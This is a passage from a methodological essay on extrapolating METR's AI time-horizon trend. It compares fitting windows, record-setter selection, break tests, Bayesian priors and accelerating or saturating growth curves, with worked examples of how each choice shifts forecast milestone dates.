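In METR's data, changing which years are included in the fit can alone change the doubling time by a factor of two. Different treatments of the human task times changed it by less than 10% in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis.

### Record-setters or a wider set

METR usually fits its trend to record-setters, the AI models with a longer horizon than every earlier model. METR counted 17 record-setters among the 33 models it measured on TH1, and 11 among the 14 on TH1.1. This selection suits a milestone defined as the date the first AI model reaches the target. A line fitted to all releases estimates the later date when a typical release will reach the target.

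Keeping only record-setters favours models whose horizons were overestimated. Suppose four companies release equally capable AI models in the same month, and each measured horizon has an independent error of 0.38 doublings, the earlier estimate for the five-point example. The highest of the four measurements will be about 0.39 doublings too high on average, or 51 days at a doubling time of 131 days. With two companies, the excess is 0.21 doublings, or 28 days.

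If this excess stays constant, it raises the whole line without changing the slope. If the field grows from two contenders to four over two years, the excess adds 0.18 doublings to the actual 5.5, so the trend looks about 3% too fast. A measurement that is too high by chance also keeps later models out of the data, because they have to beat it to be included.

One alternative is to choose models by a rule that ignores their scores. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares record-setters with a list of the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It also uses two daily series. One carries the latest record forward until the next, and the other draws a straight line between records. Drawing a line between records prevents a busy release schedule from looking like faster progress. The daily values are mostly copies of one another, so an analyst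 cannot treat them as independent when calculating a standard error. Epoch AI's main conclusions were the same for all four versions.

Adding Claude Opus 4 to the five-point example also has a small effect, moving the crossing date 19 days later, from 26 December 2027 to mid-January 2028. Claude Opus 4 came out five weeks after o3 with a horizon of 101 minutes, compared with o3's 121, so it was near the frontier but set no record.

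### Public release or internal availability

Kwa and colleagues date each AI model by the company's first public announcement. Companies have their models before they announce them, so a milestone defined by what exists inside a company comes earlier than one defined by public announcements. If the delay is always 60 days, the internal milestone comes 60 days earlier.

A changing delay also affects the slope. Suppose that OpenAI had GPT-4 for 200 days before releasing it, and that companies held each of the other four models in the example for only 60 days. Dated by internal availability, the five horizons would double every 175 days instead of every 151, so part of the public trend's apparent speed would come from companies releasing models sooner after developing them. The internal line would also cross the target in March 2028, three months after the public line, which is impossible because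 a company cannot release a model before it has one. A straight line through release dates assumes that the delay keeps shrinking, but it cannot fall below zero. Kwa and colleagues also tried estimated training dates and found their results largely unaffected, but their data covered six years, over which a few months of delay matter less.

METR warns that its published horizons do not cover all of the most capable models, and names Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent ones missing. If any of these would have set a record, the trend through record-setting models is too low at its recent end.

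METR warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable on TH1.1, but dropping every model above that limit flattens the trend, because it removes the strongest recent models and keeps the weaker ones released alongside them. It is safer to end the fitting window before the first such model was released, or to enter each of these horizons as "at least 16 hours" in a statistical model that accepts lower bounds.

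### Leaving out one AI model at a time

A simple test of any selection is to refit the line, leaving out one AI model at a time. The table shows the results for the five-point example, with Fieller's interval for the crossing date.

| AI model left out | Doubling time | Crossing date | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 151 days | December 2027 | June 2027 to October 2028 |
| GPT-4 | 120 days | June 2027 | July 2026 to December 2036 |
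| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 150 days | November 2027 | September 2027 to February 2028 |
| o3 | 152 days | January 2028 | March 2027 to September 2029 |
| GPT-5 | 153 days | January 2028 | March 2027 to October 2029 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 153 days | January 2028 | January 2027 to March 2030 |

Leaving out GPT-4 moves the date by six months and widens the interval from 17 months to more than ten years. Leaving out any other model moves the date by at most four weeks.

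Removing Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead narrows the interval to less than five months, because that model lies furthest from the line. The date hardly changes. An analyst who found a reason to exclude the model would publish a far more confident forecast from less data.

If the analyst keeps only record-setters, they have to reapply that rule each time they remove a model. Without o3, Claude Opus 4 becomes a record-setter and enters the fit. The crossing date then moves 31 days later, compared with 10 days if o3 is removed without a replacement.

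Epoch AI used the same idea to compare curves. It removed one observation at a time, or a continuous tenth of a daily series, and checked which curve then predicted best. Any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials stayed in the set of best-performing curves. Epoch AI calls this technique approximate and does not treat it as a formal test.

### Doubling times by window and suite

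METR's announcement of TH1.1 gives doubling times for three fitting windows. Brackets show 95% bootstrap intervals where METR reported them. The last column starts from Claude Opus 4.5's 320-minute horizon and uses the TH1.1 doubling time.

| Fitting window | TH1 | TH1.1 | Date for 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days | July 2028 |
| From 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) | September 2027 |
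| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | February 2027 |

The choice of window moves the date by almost 18 months. The July 2028 date would be even later if the extrapolation started from the fitted line rather than from Opus 4.5, which lies above the long-run trend.

The two suites agree over the longest window partly because they share data. METR did not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on TH1.1, so it used their TH1 horizons in both fits. The suites differ over the window that starts in 2023, mainly because of changes at its early end. Between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, TH1.1 shows 0.77 more doublings than TH1. About four fifths of that difference comes from GPT-4's horizon falling from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes, and the rest comes from a small rise in Opus 4.5's horizon.

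Doubling times estimated from a single year of releases are much less stable. For AI models released in 2024, Kwa and colleagues give 143 days in one analysis and about three months in another that left out the shortest tasks. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) gives about 185 days for 2024 and 135 for 2025. With five doublings left, the 2024 estimates of 90 and 185 days give milestone dates almost 16 months apart.

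Reports of a trend often misstate the years it covers. The online essay *METR Time Horizons*, from early 2026, gives doubling times of four months for 2024 to 2025 and three months for 2025 alone. Those figures match METR's 131 days for the window starting in 2023 and 89 days for the one starting in 2024, so the essay seems to have moved each window forward by a year. In the example, the time horizons of the four AI models from 2025 doubled every 120 days, or about four months, compared with the essay's three.

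### The November 2026 update

Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days) on TH2, which is between the TH1.1 figures for the windows from 2023 and 2024. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks that are more open-ended and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite.

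The lengths of these tasks are estimates, so the trend is exposed to the errors in human task times described earlier.

A trend on tasks with checkable answers may not apply to all research, because AI models did poorly on the open-ended tasks. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The month-long task in a TH2 forecast is therefore a month of work whose result someone can check.

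Starting from Opus 4.5, the three TH1.1 windows imply horizons of 19, 36 and 90 hours for 20 November 2026, from the longest window to the shortest. The new result from Kinniment and colleagues is up to 27 hours. Compared with 27 hours, the longest window's estimate is about half a doubling too low, the middle window's is about half a doubling too high, and the shortest window's is 1.7 doublings too high.

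The rise from 320 minutes to 27 hours took 361 days, or one doubling every 154 days, whereas TH2's own trend has a doubling every 110 days. This may be because the same AI model gets a shorter horizon on TH2 than on TH1.1. An analyst should not join horizons from two suites into one series unless some AI models have been measured on both.

### What a short window gains and loses

A trend fitted to a short window reflects a change in pace sooner, but its slope is less certain. If frontier models come out at a steady rate, halving the window makes the standard error of the slope about 2.8 times as large, because the fit has half as many points and they are spread over half the time.

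Suppose a new record-setting model appears every two months, the horizons scatter around the true trend by 0.35 doublings, and the doubling time fell from 200 days to 110 two years ago. The table shows typical results from three fitting windows.

| Fitting window | AI models | Fitted doubling time | Typical 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 6 | 110 days | 78 to 189 days |
| Last two years | 12 | 110 days | 98 to 125 days |
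| Last four years | 24 | 142 days | 132 to 154 days |

The four-year window gives a narrow interval that excludes the current doubling time. Its line also ends about three quarters of a doubling below the current horizon, because a straight line can't bend where the pace changed. With five doublings left before the milestone, the two errors together make the date about nine months too late. The two-year window does best here only because it happens to start when the pace changed, which an analyst would not know in advance.

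Kwa and colleagues had good reason to prefer a long window. Their early data contained only two AI models from 2023, and restricting the data to 2024 cut the doubling time from about six months to three. They concluded that no extrapolation from such data would be robust. They then wrote 66 very short tasks to measure GPT-2 and its successors and extend the trend back to 2019.

A long window also makes sense if the recent pace is temporary. *METR Time Horizons* argues that companies sped up progress by scaling up reinforcement learning, which trains an AI model by rewarding successful attempts. Once this training takes a large share of computing power, companies can no longer expand it so quickly. The essay predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 and an eventual return to a seven-month doubling time. Even so, two years of doubling every three and a half months would leave horizons about ten times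 as long as the old trend predicted. An analyst who expects the old pace to return should therefore use the old slope but start from the current horizon. The 3.6-month figure for November 2026 shows no slowdown so far.

The main argument for a short window is that old AI models reveal little about how companies train new ones. Cotra based her January 2026 forecast mostly on the long-run trend, which implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, she judged the forecast much too conservative because of the result for Claude Opus 4.6.

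Short windows are also more sensitive to how METR analyses its data, because the latest horizons depend most on that analysis. In March 2026, for example, METR corrected its curve fitting, which lowered recent horizons more than earlier ones. The correction barely changes the slope in a six-year window, but in the four-model example, lowering only the last horizon by 20% lengthens the doubling time from 120 days to 139.

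### Testing for a break

Kwa and colleagues reported a *p*-value of 0.006 for o3. If the 2019–2025 trend had continued unchanged, an AI model would be that far from it about six times in a thousand. This is reasonable evidence of a faster pace if they tested o3 because it was the newest model. If they tested it because it stood out, the relevant figure is the probability that at least one of their 12 frontier models would be that far from the trend, which is about 7% if the models are treated as independent.

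A single model above the line also cannot separate a lasting change in pace from a one-off jump. A fuller test compares one line through all the data with separate lines before and after a chosen date. Write *R*₁ for the sum of squared gaps around the single line, *R*₂ for the sum around the two lines, and *n* for the number of AI models. The statistic is

$$F = \frac{(R_1 - R_2)/2}{R_2/(n-4)}$$

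A large *F* means that the second line reduces the gaps by more than chance would easily explain.

The six-point data, which add the November 2023 version of GPT-4 to the five-point example, are compatible with a single line, although they seem to contain an obvious break. The two models from 2023 have horizons of 3.5 and 3.6 minutes, which implies a doubling time of 16 years, while the horizons of the four from 2025 doubled every 120 days. With a break at the start of 2024, *R*₁ is 1.735, *R*₂ is 0.226 and *F* is 6.7. For six points and four fitted numbers, that *F* gives a *p*-value of 0.13.

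That *p*-value is valid only if the analyst chose the break date before seeing the horizons. Six points can be split in three places with at least two models on each side, and the split at the start of 2024 gives the largest *F*. If the analyst tried all three and reported the best, a simple correction multiplies the *p*-value by three, to 0.39. The same problem arises when an analyst looks at a plot and starts the fitting window where it bends.

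Kwa and colleagues left formally testing whether the trend changed in 2024 to future work. Epoch AI later looked for a break in four measures of AI capability, including METR's TH1.1 horizons. One of its candidate curves allowed a single break, which a program kept only if it improved the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that rewards a closer fit and penalises extra parameters. With 11 record-setting models and two extra parameters, the break would have to reduce the sum of squared gaps between the curve and the data by about 35% to be kept.

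Epoch AI then tested each curve's predictions by fitting it to early data, measuring the error over the following six months, adding one observation and repeating the process. On three of the four measures, the best predictions came from fitting one straight line to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, and another to all other models. The reasoning models had a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the exact rate remains uncertain.

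This is stronger evidence than a good fit to past data, but it still involves some hindsight, because the idea of separating reasoning models came after their results were known. The fourth measure, based on a machine-learning test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. However, it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a break would have been hard to detect.

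A straight-line fit treats the jump as faster growth, which moves the forecast milestone date earlier. Suppose horizons double every 200 days and also jump once, by 1.5 doublings, halfway through a 700-day window. The fitted doubling time would be 122 days, and the forecast for a target five doublings away would be more than a year too early. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* saw this pattern in the 80% horizons, which rose quickly up to o3 and then seemed to return to their earlier slope.

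The flat range of difficulty that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes may also have exaggerated the speed-up in 2024. During that year, horizons on TH1 rose from about 6 minutes for Claude 3 Opus to 29 minutes for the later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all within that range. The flat range cannot fully explain the speed-up, because Epoch AI also found acceleration on two measures that do not use human task times.

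### Progress at Anthropic since October 2025

The latest proposed break is in October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval roughly 1.3 to 3 times).

Outsiders can check little of this. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

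The estimate also depends on the window used for comparison. On TH1.1, horizons doubled every 89 days from 2024, a period that covers nearly the same months as METR's baseline. At twice that pace, they would double every 44 days, far faster than the 110-day doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues reported for public AI models. The two results can both be right, because one concerns a single company and includes evidence from inside it, while the other concerns time horizons on a new suite.

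Applying the speed-up to the horizon trend would shorten the nine and a half months that remain at 110 days per doubling to about seven, five or three months, for multipliers of 1.3, 2 and 3. But some of the AI models used to estimate the 110-day figure probably came out after October 2025. If so, the figure already includes part of the speed-up, and applying the multiplier would count that part twice. A forecaster who wants to include the speed-up should apply the multiplier to a trend fitted only to AI models released before October 2025, and show the date with and without the multiplier.

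## Bayesian models of scores and trend together

METR estimates the horizons first and then the trend, but a Bayesian analysis can estimate both at once. Its statistical model treats the difficulty of every task, the ability of every AI model and the slope of the trend as unknowns, each with a prior. Software then generates several thousand posterior draws, each containing a value for every unknown. Values appear among the draws in proportion to their probability given the priors and the test results.

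Each draw contains a complete trend, so it gives a date for the milestone. The middle 95% of those dates is a 95% credible interval. The analyst doesn't have to add up the errors separately, because a draw in which the long tasks are unusually easy also has shorter horizons and a later date. The credible interval includes the error that AI models share, which the Fieller interval leaves out. The other advantage is that the analyst has to state their beliefs about the trend as numbers, which readers can then dispute.

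### From test results to a date

Jonas Moss built a statistical model of this kind for TH1.1 in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. It uses item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students fairly when exam questions differ in difficulty. The chance *p* that an AI model completes a task depends on its ability *θ* minus the task's difficulty *d*:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a(\theta - d)$$

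The number *a* measures how sharply a task separates strong AI models from weak ones. This slope is specific to each task in Moss's curve, whereas the corresponding slope in METR's curve is specific to each AI model.

The next equation links difficulty to the human task time *t*:

$$d = \alpha + \kappa \ln t + u$$

The random part *u* allows two one-hour tasks to differ in difficulty. Moss estimated its standard deviation at 1.51, equivalent to a factor of 4.7 in task length. A ten-minute task that is one standard deviation harder than average for its length is therefore about as hard for AI models as a typical 47-minute task. The straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of time has some outside support, since *BRIDGE* (2026) found approximately the same relation across several benchmarks. However, the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes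 is evidence against it.

Finally, ability follows a curve in the release date *x*, plus a random part *v* because AI models released on the same day are not equally capable. For exponential growth the curve is a straight line:

$$\theta = \gamma_0 + \gamma_1 x + v$$

The 50% horizon on the trend is the task length at which average difficulty equals the trend's ability. It doubles every *κ* ln 2/*γ*₁ years. In an invented draw with *κ* = 0.98 and ability rising by 1.9 a year, the doubling time is 4.3 months. If the same draw puts the horizon at 5 hours at the start of 2026, it reaches 167 hours in October 2027. Another draw might have ability rising by 1.7 a year from a horizon of 4 hours, in which case the horizon reaches 167 hours in February 2028. Moss's software produced 4,000 draws.

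Assuming exponential growth, Moss estimated a doubling time of 4.3 months (131 days), with a 95% credible interval of 3.7 to 5.1 months (113 to 155 days). METR's two-stage method gave the same 131 days for AI models released since 2023, with a bootstrap interval of 107 to 161 days. The interval from Moss's joint analysis is about a fifth narrower, which is suspicious because that analysis was meant to include more sources of error.

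Fitting the scores and trend together also changes the individual horizon estimates. Kwa and colleagues avoided item response theory partly because it makes one AI model's score depend on how the others performed. Adding the trend goes further, pulling every AI model's estimate towards the curve. Suppose AI models typically lie 0.3 doublings from the trend and the measurement error is 0.5 doublings. An AI model measured at one doubling above the trend is then estimated to be only about a quarter of a doubling above it, because most of the gap is probably noise. This correction is sensible for a result like Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon, which depends on a few long tasks. But if progress has sped up, it also pulls the newest results back towards the old trend.

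### Human times as unknowns

Moss warns that all his credible intervals are too narrow, because he treated the human task times as known. He had only one published time per task and thought leaving out the uncertainty in those times could matter a great deal.

The remedy is another equation. If *r* is a recorded human time and *e* its error, then

$$\ln r = \ln t + e$$

and the true time *t* becomes one more unknown, which varies from draw to draw. The difficulty is that *e* and *u* look alike in the AI results. If AI models keep failing a task labelled one hour, the task may be unusually hard for AI, or it may really take people three hours. Only repeated human attempts can separate the two explanations. Moss expected that with one time per task the answer would come mostly from the prior.

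Korenblit, a data-science student who commented on the essay, found METR's individual attempts in its public data and added the missing layer. The errors had heavy tails, meaning that a few attempts took far longer or shorter than the rest. Student's *t* distribution fitted them much better than the log-normal that METR assumes, and the Weibull that Moss had suggested fitted worst. The choice of distribution affects the horizons because, under a log-normal, one very slow attempt can shift a task's estimated time too far.

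Alex Barry's Bayesian version of METR's analysis differs from Moss's mainly in how it treats tasks that nobody had timed. Barry modelled timed and estimated tasks separately instead of using a single *u* for all of them. He defined the horizon only for timed tasks, as the length at which an AI model's expected success rate on a single attempt equals the chosen threshold. His 50% horizons were often somewhat longer than METR's, but mostly within the uncertainty. This fits METR's March 2026 statement that more complex statistical models seemed unlikely to move the horizons outside its existing intervals.

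Barry has since joined Epoch AI, which in November 2026 adopted a Bayesian method for its Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many benchmarks. He and Emilia Álvarez describe the change in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (2026). Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists all the model's priors, including one that treats every capability between −50 and 50 on an internal scale as equally likely.

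Unlike Moss, Epoch AI doesn't use release dates, so its index doesn't model a trend or estimate a milestone date. To estimate one, an analyst should fit a line to each posterior draw of the scores and collect the dates when the lines cross the milestone score. Using only the published intervals ignores correlations between the errors in the scores. It also makes the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 appear to have no error, because Epoch AI sets them to 130 and 150 to fix the scale.

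### How much the prior matters with few AI models

Analysts who start from different priors reach similar estimates when they have enough data, but trends in frontier models often have too little. The four AI models from 2025 in the earlier example give a slope of 0.00831 doublings a day, or one doubling every 120 days, with a standard error of 0.00159 doublings a day.

An analyst might doubt so fast a pace because the long-run trend is much slower. As an illustration, take a prior centred on 0.0050 doublings a day, or one doubling every 200 days, with a standard deviation of 0.0015. If both the prior and the error in the data are normal, the posterior is also normal, and its centre is a weighted average:

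$$\text{slope} = \frac{m/v^2 + b/\text{SE}^2}{1/v^2 + 1/\text{SE}^2}, \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1/v^2 + 1/\text{SE}^2}}$$

Here *m* and *v* are the centre and standard deviation of the prior, and *b* and SE are the slope and standard error from the data. The prior gets 53% of the weight and the data 47%. The posterior slope is 0.0066 with a standard deviation of 0.0011, so the doubling time is about 153 days (95% interval 115 to 226).

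The table shows the calculation repeated with a prior ten times as wide and with one a third as wide. The dates are extrapolated from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes, which is assumed to be exact.

| Standard deviation of the prior | Doubling time | 95% interval | Date for 167 hours | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0150 (vague) | 121 days | 88 to 193 days | July 2027 | February 2027 to July 2028 |
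| 0.0015 | 153 days | 115 to 226 days | December 2027 | June 2027 to December 2028 |
| 0.0005 (tight) | 189 days | 160 to 229 days | June 2028 | January 2028 to January 2029 |

The same four test results give dates 11 months apart under different priors. The tight prior also gives the shortest interval, and nearly all of that precision comes from the prior rather than the data.

When GPT-4 is included, bringing the fit to five AI models, the slope's standard error falls to 0.00045, and the middle prior moves the doubling time only from 151 days to 154. Long-run evidence can therefore enter either as old AI models in the fit or as a prior, but it shouldn't enter as both. An analyst who takes the prior from METR's 2019–2025 trend has already used some of the 2025 results, and would count them twice by also fitting them as data.

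The table's intervals are also too narrow, because they were calculated as if the standard error were known exactly. Using Student's *t* distribution to account for its uncertainty, with the middle prior, gives a doubling time of about 160 days and an interval of 116 to about 300 days. The late end of the date interval moves from December 2028 to January 2030.

The vague prior in the table gives an implausibly high 37% chance that horizons are shrinking. With a flat prior, the result depends on the scale on which the prior is flat. A prior that is flat on the slope gives a posterior median doubling time of 120 days, while one that is flat on doubling times between one month and two years gives 131 days and puts the milestone about eight weeks later.

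The middle prior gives only about a 2% chance to a doubling time below four months, although METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) had already raised the possibility that the doubling time was four months in 2024. An analyst who took that possibility seriously would have chosen a wider prior, or one with a second peak near four months.

### Checking the model

Analysts first check whether the software has found the posterior by running it several times from different starting points. The runs should agree. Epoch AI uses four runs and repeats the fit with more draws if the runs differ by more than a small tolerance. Agreement shows that the computation worked, but the statistical model can still be wrong.

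The analyst next tests sensitivity to the priors by doubling and halving the width of each important one, refitting, and reporting how far the date moves. Moss did not do this. AI coding tools had chosen his priors, and he expected the priors to matter little because there was so much data. That is plausible for the task difficulties, which are estimated from thousands of runs, but less safe for the trend, because those runs come from only about fifteen AI models and more runs of the same models add no points to the trend. Korenblit tested one prior, on the error in estimated task times. Widening it so that 80% of estimates were within a factor of 5 of the truth, instead of a factor of 2.8, changed little.

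Simulated data can show whether the intervals contain the true value as often as they should. The analyst picks a true doubling time, generates successes and failures for the real tasks and release dates, and fits the model to them. Over 100 such data sets, about 95 of the 95% intervals should contain the true doubling time, though chance alone could produce anything from 91 to 99. Breaking an assumption on purpose is more informative. Generating data with noisy human times, then fitting the model as if those times were exact, would show how much too narrow Moss's intervals are. Moss himself suggested a short simulation of the human times. If the intervals were 20% too narrow, the stated 95% intervals would contain the true value only about 88% of the time.

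To test the trend, an analyst also has to remove every result from the newest AI models, refit, and predict how those models will do. Hiding only some tasks, as METR and Nguyen and Fithian did to compare success curves, does not test the trend, because an AI model's other results still indicate its ability and the hidden results can be predicted well even if the trend is poor. Removing AI models at random is a weaker test than removing the newest, since for most of them the fit still includes models released before and after.

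A small version of this test is possible with Claude Opus 4.6, because the 2025 fit didn't include it. The intervals below are 95% prediction intervals for the model's horizon, with the scatter treated as known.

| Prior | Predicted horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 9.0 hours | 4.5 to 18 hours |
| Middle | 6.9 hours | 3.7 to 13 hours |
| Tight | 5.7 hours | 3.3 to 9.6 hours |

METR's published horizon of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 is outside the tight prior's interval and close to the top of the middle one. This is only mild evidence against the tight prior, because METR's correction for noisy task times lowers the horizon to between seven and eight hours, which all three intervals contain. A full Bayesian model can avoid some of this ambiguity by predicting the successes and failures themselves instead of the horizon METR computed from them. In November, Kinniment and colleagues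 reported a doubling time of about 110 days on a different suite, which is inside the vague prior's interval and below the other two.

Finally, the analyst should compare each posterior with its prior to see what the data contributed. In the 2025 example, the standard deviation of the slope falls by only 27%, from 0.0015 to 0.0011, but with GPT-4 included it falls by 71%. Moss fitted a finite-time singularity, a curve on which the horizon becomes infinite on a particular date, and found that the posterior for that date was practically the same as the prior. Curves with distant singularities are nearly alike over the years already observed, so they fit test results up to late 2025 about equally well. A credible interval for the singularity date would have looked like any other forecast, but it would have reflected Moss's prior almost entirely.

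## Averaging over growth curves that fit the past equally well

In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss fitted four curves for the growth of AI ability to the TH1.1 results. A linear trend in ability makes the time horizon grow exponentially. A quadratic trend accelerates, a power law can accelerate or slow down (the fitted one accelerates), and a saturating curve levels off at a ceiling. All four predicted held-out results about equally well, but they give very different mean dates for reaching a 50% horizon of one month or 125 years.

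| Trend in ability | One month | 95% credible interval | 125 years | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 | March 2028 to May 2029 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | March 2027 to October 2028 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027 to January 2029 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
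| Saturating | almost never | none | almost never | none |

The choice among the curves that reach the targets moves the one-month date by 10 months and the 125-year date by 31 months. Each interval is calculated as if its own curve were correct, so it can exclude another curve's mean date. For example, the linear curve's interval for 125 years starts in June 2031, a year and a half after the quadratic curve's mean date.

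Moss probably uses "month" to mean a calendar month of about 720 hours. If he meant 167 hours, his linear date and 4.3-month doubling time would imply a horizon of about 44 minutes in November 2025, but METR measured 320 minutes. A 167-hour target is 2.1 doublings shorter than a 720-hour one, which puts the linear date in December 2027, the same month as the five-point line.

### Why the past does not settle the choice

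Two curves fitted to the six AI models used earlier to test for a break match the data about equally well but give different milestone dates. A straight line through the logarithms of the models' horizons typically misses them by 0.66 doublings, and adding a quadratic term reduces this to 0.58. At the six release dates, the two curves are never more than half a doubling apart, which is about the error in a single horizon. Beyond the data, the distance between them grows roughly with the square of the time. The straight line reaches 167 hours in October 2027, and the quadratic reaches it in early November 2026.

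The date the quadratic predicted has already passed. For 20 November 2026, the quadratic gives a horizon of almost 200 hours and the line gives 32 hours, while Kinniment and colleagues reported up to 27 hours on their newer suite. The quadratic fitted the past better, but within a year its prediction was too high by a factor of seven. This is evidence against that quadratic but not against acceleration in general, because the same November report gives a doubling time of 110 days, which is shorter than the line's 137 days.

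Past data can rule out some curve shapes. METR reports that an exponential fitted releases up to March 2025 much better than a constant gain in minutes per year or a hyperbola. Kwa suggested that adding older AI models would also help distinguish between Moss's curves, and expected the linear trend and a slightly accelerating power law to do best on data going back to 2019. But when Moss added the older models, the four curves' scores moved closer together. All four curves were smooth and fit poorly around 2024, where the trend bends.

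### Doublings that get shorter

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* forecast included a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. It started in 2025 from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a first doubling of 4.5 months. If *H*₀ is the starting horizon, *T*₀ the first doubling time and *α* the reduction per doubling, adding up the doublings gives

$$H(t) = H_0\left(1 - \frac{\alpha t}{T_0}\right)^{\ln 2/\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

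The exponent is negative (−6.6 when *α* is 0.1), so the horizon becomes infinite when the bracket reaches zero, at *t* = *T*₀/*α*, or 45 months after the start. The pseudonymous physicist titotal derived this equation in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025) and pointed out that this date depends on neither the starting horizon nor the target.

The forecasters Nikola Jurkovic and Eli Lifland had chosen very different targets for a "superhuman coder", 1.5 months and 10 years. On this curve the two targets are only about 8 months apart, at 29 and 37 months from the start. With a constant doubling time of 4.5 months they would be 28 months apart. (These figures leave out the further speed-up from AI-assisted research that *AI 2027* added to all its curves.)

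The original forecast treated the 10% as exact. To show how little the data support any such number, titotal fitted two accelerating three-parameter curves to METR's 11 data points. The fits were almost indistinguishable, but by 2030 one curve gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. Then titotal listed six curves that someone could defend, without endorsing any.

| Curve | 1.5 months | 10 years |
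|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027*, Jurkovic's values | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Exponential at the 2024–2025 pace | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Gentler acceleration, fitted to all the data | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| Exponential at METR's long-run pace | 2031 | 2035 |
| Levelling off at 10 hours | never | never |

Results from public AI models have already contradicted three of these curves. The first two required an 80% horizon of 1.5 months by mid-2026, but the longest 50% horizon was only about 27 hours in November 2026, and 80% horizons are shorter. The 27-hour result also makes a ceiling of 10 hours hard to defend, although the table concerns 80% horizons.

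In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025), the AI Futures Project agreed that many curves fit the data. Correcting the problems that titotal and another reader had found moved Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. It also lowered the estimated chance of one arriving by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. But the group said it should have given faster-than-exponential growth more weight than its original 45%.

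Its main argument is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling can never produce. It also argues that very long tasks all depend on the same skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that masters those skills would improve on all long tasks at once. The group had doubted the first argument in its original write-up, because METR defines the horizon by a fixed success rate instead of a comparison with people, so the horizon stays finite if success keeps falling as tasks get longer. The critic titotal considers an infinite horizon unreasonable in any case, because taken literally it means a task that would take a person infinite time. In the same critique, titotal also doubts that long tasks get easier for AI, because far fewer worked examples of them exist to train on. Neither side has data on tasks that take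 people months, so a forecaster has to give both views some weight.

The group's later statistical model has a parameter for this, the "doubling difficulty growth factor", which sets how much harder or easier each doubling is than the one before. Kwa wrote for METR that this parameter alone can move the date of the first automated coder anywhere from 2028 to 2050. The table shows a simpler calculation that gives a similar spread, starting from 27 hours on 20 November 2026 with a first doubling that takes 110 days.

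| Length of each doubling relative to the last | Date for 167 hours | Date for 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | July 2027 | April 2028 |
| 0.9 | August 2027 | February 2029 |
| 1 (exponential) | September 2027 | November 2030 |
| 1.1 | September 2027 | June 2034 |
| 1.2 | October 2027 | January 2042 |

The near date moves by three months and the distant one by almost 14 years, because the changes have more doublings over which to accumulate before the distant date. The trend needs only 2.6 more doublings to reach 167 hours, but 13.2 to reach 125 years.

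### A curve that levels off

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that METR's data support a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They took the TH1 horizons of 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and fitted a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve):

$$h = \frac{\gamma}{1 + e^{-(\delta_1 d + \delta_2)}}$$

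Here *d* is the release date, *γ* is the ceiling, and *δ*₁ and *δ*₂ set the steepness and timing of the rise. The fitted curve reached its inflection point, where growth begins to slow and a sigmoid is at half its ceiling, on 6 June 2025. A comment on *tdko's Shortform*, an online thread, gives a horizon of 92 minutes for o3, released seven weeks before that date, and roughly 110 minutes for Grok 4, released five weeks after it. The horizon at the inflection point was therefore about 100 minutes, and the ceiling about 200.

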